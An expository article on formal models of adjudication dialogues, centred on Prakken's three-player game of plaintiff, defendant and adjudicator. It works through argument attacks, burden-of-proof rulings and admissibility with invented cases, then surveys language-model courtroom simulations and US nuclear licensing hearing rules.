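# Adjudication dialogues: formal models of disputes decided by a neutral third party

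## Disputes decided by a neutral third party

An adjudication dialogue is a formal model of a dispute in which two adversaries argue before a neutral third party, who rules on what they may argue and decides who wins. Most such models come from artificial intelligence and law, a field that tries to write down the rules of legal argument precisely enough for a computer to check them. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) presents the central model, which uses tools from logic and the theory of argument to define a three-player game with a plaintiff, a defendant and an adjudicator. The adjudicator represents whoever decides the dispute, whether a judge, a panel or a regulator.

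Much of the earlier formal work on argument was about persuasion dialogues, in which two parties disagree, each tries to persuade the other, and nobody else can impose an outcome. As Prakken observes, the parties fully control how such a dialogue ends, and nothing can force either of them to admit being wrong. A stubborn defendant can therefore avoid losing, however good the evidence. In court, the judge can rule against a defendant who has conceded nothing. The plaintiff therefore has to persuade the judge, and an argument that the defendant would never accept may still win the case. A formal model of such a dispute must then specify how the judge should decide between conflicting arguments, including who loses when she cannot make up her mind.

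In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that its system is safe enough for a particular use. When a challenger contests an AI developer's safety case, neither side has much reason to concede, so a regulator, like a judge, must decide whether to allow the use even though they will keep disagreeing.

### Arguments and the ways to attack them

An invented case illustrates the logical tools. A plaintiff says that her neighbour's van dented her gate. The premise of her argument, A, is that a passer-by says he saw the van hit the gate, and the conclusion is that the van hit it. The step from premise to conclusion is defeasible, meaning that it ordinarily gives a good reason to accept the conclusion but may fail when more information comes to light. Prakken notes that in the older dialogue systems of philosophical logic, a party could challenge an argument only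 by disputing its premises. The systems in AI and law, by contrast, let a party accept every premise and still attack the conclusion with a counterargument.

The neighbour has three kinds of counterargument to choose from:

- A premise attack is an argument that one of the premises is false. The passer-by never said that, the neighbour might argue, since his signed statement mentions a van and no collision.
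- A rebuttal is an argument for the opposite conclusion. The van did not hit the gate, since its tracker puts it across town all day.
- An undercutter is an argument that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. The passer-by was looking through thick fog, so his word is no reason to think that the van hit anything.

People tend to confuse rebuttals with undercutters, and the difference is important for safety arguments. A neighbour who brings up the fog takes no position on whether the van hit the gate, and may even believe it did. If his point succeeds, the plaintiff loses her reason for the claim, but nobody has shown that the claim is false. In an argument with several steps, a rebuttal or an undercutter can also attack an intermediate step.

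An attack may fail because the attacking argument is too weak. Prakken therefore says that one argument *defeats* another if it attacks the other and is not worse than it. The tracker argument and A attack each other, and as long as nobody knows which is stronger, each defeats the other. To break the tie, someone has to offer a priority argument, for instance that the tracker argument is stronger because the device logged positions automatically, while the passer-by was recalling a morning three months earlier. The tracker argument then still defeats A, but A no longer defeats it. A priority argument needs grounds like any other argument. This is useful when a judge does the weighing, because others can then inspect her reason for finding one argument stronger.

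What remains is to count up all the attacks and replies. A standard way to do it is the "grounded semantics" of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 treated arguments as mere points on a graph and the conflicts between them as arrows. With defeats as the arrows, the procedure is short:

1. Mark as justified every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Mark as overruled every argument that a justified argument defeats.
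3. Mark as justified every argument whose defeaters are all overruled, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

Any argument still without a mark is defensible: it is caught in a conflict that the arguments so far do not resolve.

Suppose the neighbour brings up the fog (argument B) and the plaintiff replies that there was no fog, since the weather station down the road recorded a clear morning (argument C). The graph is a line of three points, C → B → A. Nothing defeats C, so C is justified. C defeats B, so B is overruled. B was the only thing standing against A, so A comes out justified as well, although the plaintiff has added nothing to her original evidence about the van. Different replies from the neighbour give different results:

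| Arguments on the table | Status of A |
|---|---|
| A alone | justified |
| A and the fog undercutter | overruled |
| A, the fog undercutter and the weather record | justified |
| A and the tracker rebuttal, relative strength unknown | defensible |
| A, the tracker rebuttal and a priority argument for the tracker | overruled |

The fourth row is awkward because a judge, unlike a logician, can't leave the matter unresolved and has to decide who pays for the gate.

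Prakken uses these ideas in an argument game that he and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor devised in 1997. A proponent opens with an argument and tries to prove it justified. The players then take turns, and each must either defeat the other's last argument or move a priority argument that stops it from defeating its target. Whoever runs out of moves loses, and the proponent may not repeat an argument against the same target. If the proponent can win however the opponent plays, the opening argument is justified. In the gate dispute, the plaintiff opens with A, the neighbour answers with the fog, she produces the weather record, and he has no move left. If he plays the tracker instead, she has no move, because the proponent's arguments must defeat the opponent's without being defeated in return, so a tie is not enough.

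All of this assumes that the information is fixed. In an actual dispute, the parties supply information as they go. Argument C appears only if the plaintiff thinks of the weather station and the judge lets her use its records, so the arguments available depend partly on procedure.

### The terms of procedure

The burden of production is the duty to offer evidence on a disputed issue. The burden of persuasion determines who loses an issue if the evidence does not settle it. A party bears the tactical burden when it needs to respond because it would lose if the dispute ended now. The standard of proof is how strong the case for a claim must be before the adjudicator may accept it. Admissibility is whether the adjudicator may consider a move or a piece of evidence.

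The state of the argument alone determines who bears the tactical burden. It moves to the neighbour as soon as the plaintiff states A, and returns to her when he mentions the fog. The law or the adjudicator has to set the other burdens.

### The models before 2008

Philosophers used the courts as a model of reasoning well before anyone built computer models of it. Stephen Toulmin claimed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that "logic is generalized jurisprudence", a line quoted in the publisher's summary of Gordon (1995), *The Pleadings Game: An Artificial Intelligence Model of Procedural Justice*. Toulmin split an argument into parts that a lawyer would recognise: a claim, the data for it, a warrant that licenses the step from data to claim, the backing that gives the warrant its authority, and a possible rebuttal. In 1977 Nicholas Rescher published *Dialectics*, a theory of knowledge built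 around controversy. Gordon (1993), in *The Pleadings Game*, credits Rescher's system with being the first dialogue logic to handle defeasible arguments. On Prakken's reading, both philosophers drew on an analogy with law to defend a procedural idea of rationality, in which whether a conclusion is rational depends partly on how people reached it. The legal counterpart is procedural justice, the view that the quality of a decision depends on how the court reached it as well as on its content.

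Thomas Gordon, then at the German national research centre for computer science, turned this into a game with exact rules. His subject was pleading, the stage before trial at which the parties find out what they disagree about. In his running example Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, Miller has defaulted on both loans, and the two lenders quarrel over who gets paid first from the sale of the ship. Smith says that he secured his claim by taking possession of the tanker, as the commercial code allows. Jones replies that under the Ship Mortgage Act only the filing of a financing statement will do. Smith answers that the code is newer than the Act, and Jones that the Act is federal law, which beats state law whatever the dates. (The last two moves are priority arguments in all but name.)

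The game has two players, and neither can prolong it indefinitely, because each statement may be answered at most once. The game ends when no relevant statement is left to answer. If the parties have settled every issue, the plaintiff wins if the main claim follows from the theory they have built together, and the defendant wins if it does not. If issues remain, the game is a draw and the case goes to trial. Smith against Jones ends that way, with six claims still at issue, including whether Smith has possession and whether a ship counts as "goods". A computer can check that the players keep to the rules, and Gordon thought that such a mediation system would meet less resistance than a computer judge. Nobody in the game decides the dispute, and in a longer article of 1994 Gordon says explicitly that the judge takes no part in pleading. That article also adds a very basic Trial Game to show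 how the issues found in pleading can limit the judge's discretion afterwards.

In the same year, Hage, Leenes and Lodder, in *Hard cases*, criticized the legal software of the day for treating a legal conclusion as following from the law and the facts regardless of how it was reached. Their dialogue model includes a judge, but according to Prakken, the judge's role is to determine the truth of the parties' claims by saying "true" or "false". This breaks a deadlock but gives the loser no reasons for the decision.

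Trevor Bench-Capon's Toulmin Dialogue Game of 1998 has a referee, and Leenes's 2001 paper *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* gives the fullest comparison of that referee with a real court. The game has 16 kinds of move, so that a player can ask separately for the data, the warrant or the backing behind a claim. Three of the moves belong to the referee, who takes over after a withdrawal or in a deadlock and may invite a player to rebut, pick another open claim for discussion, or end the game. In one example, Alice claims that she and Bob have a valid contract because two witnesses heard Bob accept her offer. Bob grants the rule that offer and acceptance make a contract. The referee asks whether he wants to rebut, and Bob says that he was insane during the negotiations and produces a court's document to show it. The referee then offers Alice a rebuttal, she lets the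 point go, and the referee ends the game. A judge could hardly end the case without deciding whether Bob had defeated Alice's original claim, but Leenes remarks that Bench-Capon's rules leave this unclear.

Arno Lodder's DiaLaw (1999) went back to two players. They can claim, question, accept and withdraw, while a program checks their moves and records what each is committed to. A player who has accepted enough statements can be forced to accept what follows from them, which makes DiaLaw stricter than a plain persuasion dialogue, but players can avoid this by accepting very little. The game ends only when both players are committed to the opening claim or its proponent withdraws it. An opponent may answer each defence with another question, which Leenes thinks allows an infinite regress. If the players reach a deadlock, there is no arbiter to break it.

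Leenes held these games up against Dutch civil procedure, which ought to have been the easy comparison, because a Dutch civil court is fairly passive. It does not go looking for facts, and it must accept whatever both parties accept, even if it knows better. Yet the list of what it does is long. The court decides whether evidence is admissible and who has to prove what. It judges whether a claim has enough facts behind it, fills gaps in the parties' arguments with law and common knowledge, and assesses the evidence at the end. Small rulings of this kind can decide a case. A horse died after eating yew clippings that a man had thrown away, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that the danger of yew to horses was not a well-known fact. It followed that the man had been under no obligation to put his garden waste somewhere else. (Some commentators called it a decision by city lawyers.)

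In the games of Gordon, Bench-Capon and Lodder, a player has to prove only what he is committed to. A Dutch judge, however, can order a party who has merely questioned a claim to prove the opposite. Leenes points out that none of the three games can represent such an order.

Prakken similarly complained that the judge in earlier models, where there was one, did only very simple things, such as keeping the turns in order or pronouncing claims true or false. This is a little harsh on some of them. Gordon left the judge out of pleading because his subject was the stage before the judge decides, and Bench-Capon wanted a richer set of moves for the players. But the earlier models do leave out too much to explain why a contested case comes out the way it does. In the gate example, the adversaries make the same arguments whether or not the judge admits the tracker log, but the outcome can differ.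 If the judge excludes the log, the plaintiff wins. If the judge admits it and finds the two sides equally strong, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion.

Prakken argues that the adjudicator ultimately decides who bears the burden of proof, so a model needs a move for allocating it. He grants that, under certain assumptions, the burden can be derived from the logical form of the legal rules without a judge, as some researchers had hoped. He published a first version of such a model in 2001. The simplified 2008 version divides the dispute into an argumentation phase and a decision phase. During the argumentation phase, the adversaries argue and the adjudicator only regulates. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator makes moves, settling the dispute by adding arguments.

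## How an adjudication dialogue proceeds, move by move

The argumentation phase of Prakken's game is a sequence of numbered moves by the plaintiff, the defendant and the adjudicator. Each move consists of a speech act and, in most cases, a target, which is the earlier move it answers. The adversaries have five speech acts:

- *claim p*: assert p, as the plaintiff does to open the dispute
- *why p*: dispute p and ask for a reason to believe it
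- *argue A*: put forward an argument, with its premises and its conclusion
- *concede p*: accept something the other side has asserted
- *retract p*: withdraw one's own statement

The adjudicator has three moves of her own. She uses *burden* to decide which adversary must produce evidence on a disputed statement, *illegal* to strike out a move that breaks the rules of legal procedure, and *terminate* to end the phase. Any player can also *pass*, which ends a turn.

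### Attacks, surrenders and the current winner

Every reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it. The permitted combinations are as follows.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| *claim p* | *why p*; *illegal* | *concede p* |
| *why p* | an argument for p; *why not-p*; a *burden* ruling that its speaker must prove not-p; *illegal* | *retract p* |
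| *argue A* | *why* aimed at a premise; a counterargument; *illegal* | *concede* a premise or the conclusion |
| *concede p* or *retract p* | *illegal* | none |
| *burden*, *illegal*, *pass*, *terminate* | none | none |

A *why* move counts as an attack even though it contains no evidence, so whoever makes a statement must be ready to support it unless the adjudicator decides otherwise.

Because each reply has exactly one target, the moves form a tree with the opening claim at its root. A move is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it or if all the attacking replies to it are *out*, and otherwise it is *out*. A move nobody has answered is therefore in. To find the status of the opening claim, one works back from the unanswered moves at the tips of the branches. The plaintiff is currently winning if the claim is in, and otherwise the defendant is.

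One side is thus ahead at every moment, even when the arguments are evenly matched. In the gate dispute, the tracker log left the plaintiff's argument merely defensible, but in the dialogue game the same exchange would put the neighbour ahead until the plaintiff found an answer. The dialogue status also reflects moves that a comparison of arguments leaves out, such as an unanswered question or a ruling by the adjudicator.

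### Turns and rulings

The plaintiff moves first. A turn may contain several moves, and when an adversary passes, the adjudicator takes over. She decides whether the moves just made were procedurally correct, then whether to say anything about the burden of production, then whether to end the phase. If she passes, the turn goes to whichever party is currently losing, so the turn order reflects the tactical burden.

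The adversaries may reply to any earlier move by the other side, return to a point they had left, and attack the same move in several ways. But nobody may reply to their own move, make the same reply to the same move twice, or attack a move after surrendering to it. The adjudicator has less freedom. During this phase she cannot put forward an argument or ask a question, and she can rule only on moves from the turn that has just ended. If she doesn't exclude a late document right after the turn in which it was introduced, she can no longer do so.

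The adjudicator can usually stay silent about the burden of production, in which case the party who made a disputed statement has to support it. She may also reverse the burden on her own initiative. If the defendant has asked *why p*, she can answer by ruling that the defendant must prove not-p. Leenes found that the earlier games lacked this kind of ruling.

In one situation the adjudicator must make a ruling. Suppose the defendant asks *why p* and the plaintiff, instead of giving a reason, asks *why not-p*. Each is now demanding proof from the other, and the rules in the table alone would let them continue indefinitely. Prakken therefore requires the adjudicator to decide at once who must produce evidence, unless she strikes out the second question as illegal. She assigns the burden of proof to a party by attacking that party's question. She may attack the first *why* even though it was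 asked before the last turn.

No one may reply to a *burden* or *illegal* ruling, so it is always in and its target is permanently out. No one may make further replies to the target either. Prakken considered letting the parties attack such rulings but decided against it because a ruling would then no longer settle the matter. He treats an appeal as the start of a new dialogue. He also suggests an extension in which the parties argue about a procedural question before the adjudicator decides it. In the 2008 version, she only announces the result and cannot state a reason for it in the formal language.

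The phase ends when the adjudicator terminates it, after which the adversaries cannot move again. She can do this at any time, but must do it once the side in the lead can no longer change, as when the defendant has conceded the main claim. In a purely mathematical game, play would continue until a player had no permitted move. Prakken added the power to terminate because real proceedings often stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the judge has heard enough.

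### A dispute over 500 euros

Prakken illustrates the rules with an invented case based partly on Dutch civil law. Move numbers are in brackets below, and most passes are left out.

The plaintiff claims that the defendant owes him 500 euros (1). He leads because nobody has answered yet. The adjudicator passes, and the turn goes to the defendant. She asks why (2) and takes the lead without offering any evidence. He replies that they concluded a valid sales contract, that he delivered, and that she did not pay (3), so he leads again.

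The defendant concedes the delivery (4) and the failure to pay (5) but disputes that there was a contract (6). The simple rule for in and out now wrongly makes argument 3 in, even though one of its premises is still in dispute. This is because conceding a premise counts as a surrender, and a move is in if the other side has surrendered to it. Prakken says the rule needs refining for such cases and refers to his 2005 two-player framework for the details. With that refinement, argument 3 is out and the defendant leads.

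The plaintiff then produces a document, says that both parties signed it, and cites the rule that a signed document of this kind makes a contract (7). He is winning again until the defendant disputes that the signature is hers (8). That one unanswered question, deep in the tree, is enough to reverse the dispute, because it puts argument 7 out. Her earlier question about the contract is then in again, so argument 3 is out, and the change carries up the tree to the claim, which is also out.

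Instead of proving that the signature is the plaintiff's, the defendant asks why it should *not* be hers (9). This briefly puts him ahead, because her question now has an unanswered attack against it. But each party is now demanding proof from the other, so the adjudicator has to rule. Under the law of the example, a party who relies on a disputed signature must show that it is authentic, unless the document is an affidavit. The adjudicator puts the burden on the defendant (10), and the plaintiff regains the lead. The defendant then gives the evidence he had tried to avoid giving, that the signature looks like three others known to be hers (11), and this puts him ahead for the last time.

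In her next turn the defendant produces another signature of her own that looks different (12), which rebuts his comparison. She also argues that she was insane when she agreed, so the rule about signed documents does not apply (13). Either attack alone is enough to put argument 7 out, so the plaintiff has to answer both. He never answers the one about the handwriting, so the defendant leads from move 12 until the end of the phase, whether or not her insanity argument succeeds.

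The plaintiff disputes that the defendant was insane (14), she produces a court's document declaring her so (15), and he disputes that it comes from a court (16). This time the adjudicator intervenes without being forced to. She rules that the plaintiff must prove the document is not genuine, because it looks official and the law presumes such documents genuine (17). He submits a laboratory report that it is a forgery (18). The adjudicator, who received the report after the written stage had closed, excludes it (19). Had she admitted it, the report would have defeated the court's document and the insanity argument that relied on it. The plaintiff next argues that even if the defendant was insane, he could not have known it, so the insanity rule does not apply (20). The defendant asks why not (21), and he says that she looked normal all the time (22). The adjudicator then terminates the phase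 (23).

At that point the tree looks like this, leaving out the two concessions and the termination:

```
1 claim: 500 euros owed (out)
  2 why? (in)
    3 contract, delivery, no payment (out)
      6 why a contract? (in)
        7 signed document (out)
          8 why her signature? (in)
            9 why not her signature? (out)
              10 burden on plaintiff (in)
            11 resembles three signatures (out)
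              12 differs from another one (in)
          13 she was insane (out)
            14 why insane? (out)
              15 court's document (in)
                16 why a court's document? (out)
                  17 burden on plaintiff (in)
                18 laboratory report (out)
                  19 illegal (in)
            20 he could not have known (in)
              21 why not? (out)
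                22 she looked normal (in)
```

The plaintiff is ahead on insanity but behind on the signature, so he is behind overall. The adjudicator's closing moves will reverse both results, but the defendant will still win.

The order of play in this example breaks the turn-taking rule. The plaintiff trails from move 12 on, so every pass by the adjudicator should return the turn to him, yet the defendant speaks at moves 15 and 21. If the players had followed the rule, the plaintiff could have disputed her insanity at move 14 and then passed repeatedly while still behind on the signature. The defendant would never have had a turn to produce the court's document. If the adjudicator had then closed the phase and preferred the plaintiff's evidence on the signature, he would have won, unless the adjudicator found an argument for insanity herself. A party could therefore gain by staying behind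 on one issue to keep the other side from speaking on another.

The two-player framework avoids this problem because either side may speak at any time, and the example fits that looser rule better. A working procedure based on the 2008 rules would have to give an adversary a turn whenever she has an attack to answer, even if she is ahead overall.

### Permitted moves and wise ones

The word "illegal" is slightly misleading in this game because a move can break either of two sets of rules. The protocol rules keep the discussion coherent by determining who may speak and which moves can answer which, and a move that breaks them doesn't count as part of the dialogue. The laboratory report satisfied all of these rules, because it was the plaintiff's turn and an argument that the document was forged is a proper answer to an argument that relies on it. The plaintiff instead broke a rule of legal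 procedure about deadlines. Such rules differ between courts, and only the adjudicator enforces them, which she must do by making a move herself.

Neither set of rules specifies which moves are good strategy. The plaintiff was allowed to try to make the defendant prove that the signature was not hers (9), but the law was against him and he gained nothing. When she disputed the contract itself three moves earlier, he produced his evidence without being told to, because he knew that a party who asserts a contract has to prove it.

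His silence about the handwriting was a bigger risk. He could not repeat his comparison with the three signatures, because the protocol bars a party with the burden of persuasion from using the same argument twice in one line of the dispute. Prakken assumes at this stage that the plaintiff has that burden on every issue. But he could have asked the defendant to show that the odd signature was different, or looked for new evidence. That would have put him ahead on the signature, at least for a while. By leaving the point alone, he made his case depend on the adjudicator finding his evidence stronger.

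Bad play can even make the result of the dialogue differ from what the arguments support. For the two-player framework, Prakken proved that the opening claim is in exactly when the arguments whose premises nobody disputes make it justified, provided that two conditions hold. No player may have surrendered anything, since players can concede points unnecessarily, and the players must have made every relevant argument that they could build from the premises already stated. A plaintiff who retracts a sound claim loses, and one who overlooks an argument that would have saved the claim may lose too. Prakken left for later work the question of whether a similar result holds once an adjudicator joins the dialogue.

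An adjudicator who follows the rules perfectly can thus still reach a poor result because a party played badly. However, the rules make it possible to find where the dialogue went wrong. In the contract dispute, one can show that the plaintiff was behind from move 12 on, and why.

### Courts simulated with language models

Recent simulations use language models in the same three roles. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue et al., 2025) builds two simulated courtrooms from Chinese court records, one from 93 civil judgments and the other from 69 criminal judgments. It tests 17 models as the judge, while GPT-4o plays the parties and their lawyers.

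In these courtrooms the procedure is part of the judge's prompt. The researchers tell the model to be neutral, list the stages of the trial with the steps in each, and ask it to begin every utterance by naming the person it is addressing. The five stages of a civil trial are preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision. A program passes the judge's words to the person named, collects the reply, and repeats this until the judge ends the trial or the hearing reaches 50 rounds in a civil case or 35 in a criminal case. If the judge fails to ask for the defendant's evidence, the trial can still continue, but the judge loses marks afterwards. Prakken's game, by contrast, excludes any move that breaks the protocol from the dialogue.

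The participants' roles also differ. In the formal game, the adversaries choose what to raise and the adjudicator reacts, whereas the simulated judge runs the hearing and the others speak when addressed. The judge also questions both sides and, before the trial opens, receives facts that a third party has already established. No step listed for the stages before judgment requires a ruling on admissibility or the burden of proof. The opposition is also rather mild, since the researchers instruct the criminal defendant to reply that he has no objection whenever the judge asks about the evidence.

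Jia and colleagues mainly measured whether the judge could get through the agenda. A stage counts as complete only if the judge has carried out every required action in it, and a judge who recites the whole trial in one speech fails. GPT-4o did best in the civil court, scoring 85.8 out of 100 for completed stages, followed by Gemma 3 27B with 68.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 65.3. DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length, completed no stages, and its civil trials lasted 1.2 rounds on average. Trials most often failed because the judge never delivered a judgment. Small errors could also disrupt a hearing. In one, GPT-4o left out the line naming its addressee, and the conversation got stuck in a loop.

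Completing the agenda did not guarantee a good decision. Even GPT-4o scored only 28.5 out of 100 for how well its civil judgments matched the real ones. In the criminal court, Gemma 3 27B completed the most stages but identified the right charge in only 49.3 percent of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed slightly fewer and identified it in 88.4 percent. Models that score high on following procedure do tend to score high on the accuracy of their judgments. Jia and colleagues conclude that following procedure is necessary for accurate judgments, but their results do not establish this, because more capable models may simply be better at both, and a judge who never reaches a judgment cannot score for its content.

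The procedural scores also call for some caution. GPT-4o marked the trials, including its own, and its marks for the civil court differed most from those of human evaluators with law degrees. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would follow a script.

Two other projects fix the sequence of stages in the simulation and test whether a hearing improves the decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, compared predicted sentences with the real ones in 200 criminal cases. With a simulated trial, their system correctly predicted in 73 percent of cases whether the court had granted probation, compared with 50.5 percent without one. The simulated trial also reduced the average error in the length of prison terms from 41 to 35 percent of the real term.

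The gains in civil cases were smaller. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 100 civil trials and had Kimi-K2.5 grade each judgment against the real one. When Kimi-K2.5 was also the judge, the hearing raised the total score only from 5.11, for judgments written directly from the facts, to 5.19. With other models as judge, the score rose by about a third of a point. The hearing helped most in deciding who was liable for what, which makes sense because the parties spend much of it arguing about that.

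Chen and colleagues then varied the conditions on a subset of 30 cases, where the baseline score was 5.47. A more forceful plaintiff raised the score to 5.82, and a more forceful defendant lowered it to 4.91. The researchers suggest that a plaintiff who argues clearly makes the claims and remedies easier for the judge to set out. Telling the judge to be formalist lowered the score to 4.84, and telling it to look to substance lowered it to 4.57. Because these opposite instructions both lowered the score, it is hard to tell what effect either one has, and with 30 cases and no margins of error, some of these differences may be noise.

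Changing the order in which the parties presented their evidence lowered the score to 5.09. If that effect is real, it is an important difference from the formal game, where only the tree determines whether a move is in or out. Two hearings with the same moves attached to the same targets therefore have the same current winner, even if the moves came in a different order. The order of the evidence could still sway an adjudicator's judgment of which argument is stronger, but in Prakken's game she would have to express that preference as an argument of her own.

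The two approaches could be combined. A language model could play any of the three roles while a program rejects any move that the table of replies does not allow, requires a burden ruling when two demands for proof conflict, and works out the current winner. The model would supply the content of the arguments and rulings, and the procedure would no longer depend only on the model's memory of a prompt.

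## Rulings on admissibility

A program can check whether a move is a proper reply to its target, but whether a document arrived too late to count depends on the particular court's procedure. In Prakken's game, the adjudicator decides this and can rule the move *illegal*. The ruling permanently excludes the move and changes what the arguments logically support, because any later check of the outcome must leave out the move's premises.

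Excluding evidence is different from finding it weak. An adjudicator who distrusts a laboratory can admit its report and then, in the decision phase, state what is wrong with it as an undercutter. If she excludes the report because it was late, she never considers how good it is, and it may be accurate.

The party who loses the ruling can't file the same argument again, because the protocol bars two identical replies to the same move. He can try a different argument for the same point, perhaps by calling the technician who examined the paper, and the adjudicator then has to decide whether to allow it. The ruling covers only one move. If the report bore on a second issue, the plaintiff could cite it there too, and the adjudicator would have to strike it again.

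The adjudicator can strike concessions as well as arguments. This matters most when a defendant concedes the main claim because, under Prakken's rules, the adjudicator would then have to end the phase with the plaintiff permanently ahead. She can prevent this only by ruling the concession illegal, for instance because the lawyer who made it had no authority to concede.

### What the late laboratory report was worth

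In the dispute over 500 euros, the plaintiff tries to show with a late laboratory report that the court's document on the defendant's insanity is a forgery. The adjudicator excludes the report.

Only the adjudicator's decisions on the remaining points show how much this weakened his case. She accepts his evidence about the signature but rejects his argument that he could not have known of the insanity, because he might have found out by checking the court's register. The report would have made a difference.

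| Issue | With the report | Without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant sign? | The plaintiff's evidence prevails | The plaintiff's evidence prevails |
| Was she insane? | The report defeats the court's document | The court's document stands |
| Could the plaintiff have known? | Makes no difference | His argument fails |
| Does she owe 500 euros? | Yes | No |

Prakken finds that the plaintiff has a winning strategy in the argument game if the report is counted. The plaintiff can successfully answer each attack on his main argument, and the defendant can't build another without introducing new premises. If the report is excluded, the defendant has the winning strategy.

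Yet excluding the report did not change who was winning at the time. The plaintiff had not answered the defendant's point about the handwriting, so he would have been losing until the decision phase even if the report had been admitted. An adjudicator who considered only who was currently winning would have thought the report unimportant. To judge how much an exclusion matters, she would have to consider how the case would turn out under each way of resolving the other open questions.

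The comparison also assumes that admitting the report would have changed nothing else. If it had been admitted, the defendant might have disputed the laboratory's method or called the clerk who issued the document. She had no reason to do either once the report was excluded. We can therefore conclude only that the exclusion was decisive given what the parties actually said. A full hearing on the forgery could have gone either way.

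### Rules of reason and rules of court

The adjudicator can strike a move for breaking a deadline but not for breaking the protocol. This is partly because Prakken defines a protocol as a set of permitted dialogues, so a sequence of moves that breaks it is not a dialogue of that kind, and the adjudicator has nothing to strike. He also regards the protocol rules as rational rules for any adjudication dialogue, so a Dutch court and an American agency could use the same game with different rules of evidence.

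However, the game doesn't contain those rules of evidence. The adjudicator can strike any move from the last turn for any reason, and a careless ruling has the same force as a sound one. To judge whether she was right to exclude the report, one has to check the court's rules on late evidence. Prakken mentions evaluating an adjudicator's decisions against the rules of a procedure as one use of studying procedures formally.

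The line between the two kinds of rule is not always obvious. A ban on attacking one's own statements looks like a requirement of reason, and a page limit is plainly a matter of local practice, but Gordon's rule that players may answer each statement at most once could be either. It keeps the game finite, which any sensible procedure needs, but a court could just as sensibly allow two answers. Prakken points to a system that Gerard Vreeswijk published in 2000, in which the players can debate the protocol itself.

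### Arguing about admissibility before the ruling

In the 2008 game, the plaintiff has no way to defend his late report before the adjudicator excludes it. Prakken proposes an extension in which the players would argue that a move is illegal, replacing the bare *illegal* ruling. The other side could then dispute the premises or bring a counterargument, as with any other argument, and the adjudicator would decide the question in the usual way. Prakken suggests the same treatment for disputes about the burden of production.

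In the contract dispute, the defendant might argue that the report is inadmissible because it arrived after the written stage. Suppose the plaintiff had first seen the court's document just before that stage closed. He could admit that the report was late but argue that the deadline does not apply to evidence answering a document the other side produced at the last minute. This argument is an undercutter, since it accepts the defendant's premise but denies that it justifies exclusion in this case. The adjudicator would have to choose between the two arguments, and a reader could see the reasons for her choice.

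Prakken notes that, with this extension, the parties may have to finish arguing about admissibility before they return to the main dispute, which could mean separate argumentation and decision phases at each level. An argument about admissibility may itself be late or improper, and an objection to it could add another level. A working version would need a limit on these levels, such as a rule that the adjudicator decides objections to objections without hearing the parties.

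The adjudicator's ruling ends the argument over admissibility. Prakken's reason is that a ruling open to attack would settle nothing. That is a good reason when modelling courts as they are, but it doesn't show how final a court's or regulator's rulings ought to be.

Finality also has practical advantages. Each party needs to know what it has to answer. If the excluded laboratory report could still be admitted later, the defendant would have to prepare a rebuttal just in case. A party with a weak case could also delay the decision by contesting every ruling.

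Making admissibility rulings final does more harm when the adjudicator wrongly excludes evidence than when she wrongly admits it. She can give a wrongly admitted document little weight when she decides, but she cannot weigh one she has excluded, and the ban on identical replies would stop even her from restating the same argument against the same target. When she is unsure, she should therefore usually admit the evidence, unless the other side would need a lot of time to answer it. Hearing the parties before ruling should prevent some mistakes without reopening any rulings, and it puts reasons on record for an appeal. But if the appeal comes only after the final decision, a party whose evidence was wrongly excluded still has to go through the whole dispute without it.

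### How nuclear licensing boards decide what to hear

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the use of nuclear materials, has to settle the same questions in disputes over technical safety claims. A company applies for a licence, the agency's staff review the application, and people the licence may affect can ask for a hearing to contest it. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board presides by default. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that the boards are used because of their independence, legal and technical expertise, and ability to concentrate on adjudication.

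To get a hearing, a challenger must show standing, meaning a stake of their own in the outcome, and submit at least one admissible contention. A contention is a specific point on which the challenger disputes the application. The requirements are in the NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, known as section 2.309. For each contention, the challenger has to provide:

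- a specific statement of the issue of law or fact
- a brief explanation of the basis for the contention
- reasons why the issue is within the scope of the proceeding and material to the findings that the NRC must make
- the facts or expert opinions on which the challenger relies, with references to the sources
- enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant, including the parts of the application that the challenger disputes or the required information that it lacks

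In November 2026 the NRC published a final rule that makes the largest changes to its hearing procedure since 2004. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, the rule adds two requirements for challengers but does not raise the basic standard for admitting contentions. Challengers must now identify the legal requirement behind each contention and specify whether they are alleging that part of the application is inadequate or that something is missing. The rule covers proceedings that the agency announces on or after 3 December 2026.

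Suppose an applicant bases its flood analysis on rainfall records that stop in 1990. A challenger who argues that newer records would give a higher flood level is contesting the adequacy of the analysis. A challenger who points out that the application ignores an upstream dam is alleging an omission, which the applicant may be able to cure by supplying the missing analysis.

In Prakken's game, a defendant can take the lead over the plaintiff just by asking *why*. A licensing board would not admit that question as a contention. The challenger must first offer some facts or expert opinion to show that there is something to dispute, even though the applicant must prove its case at the hearing.

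Under section 2.325 of the NRC's rules, as rewritten in 2004, the applicant has the burden of proof unless the board orders otherwise. Boards apply the preponderance of the evidence, so the applicant must show that its claim is more likely true than not. For a licence to operate a reactor, the central safety claim is that there is reasonable assurance the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. A challenger can therefore win on an admitted contention without proving that the plant is unsafe, because the applicant loses the issue if the evidence is evenly balanced.

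Section 2.335 of the 2004 rules, however, bars the parties from contesting the NRC's regulations in a licensing hearing. If a regulation prescribes a method of calculating radiation doses, a challenger may argue that the applicant misapplied the method, but not that the method is unsound. A party may still request a waiver of the regulation on the ground that, in the special circumstances of the case, applying it would not serve its purpose. A waiver request works like an undercutter, since the challenger disputes only whether the regulation should apply in this case. Anyone who thinks the regulation itself is wrong has to ask the agency to change it in a separate procedure.

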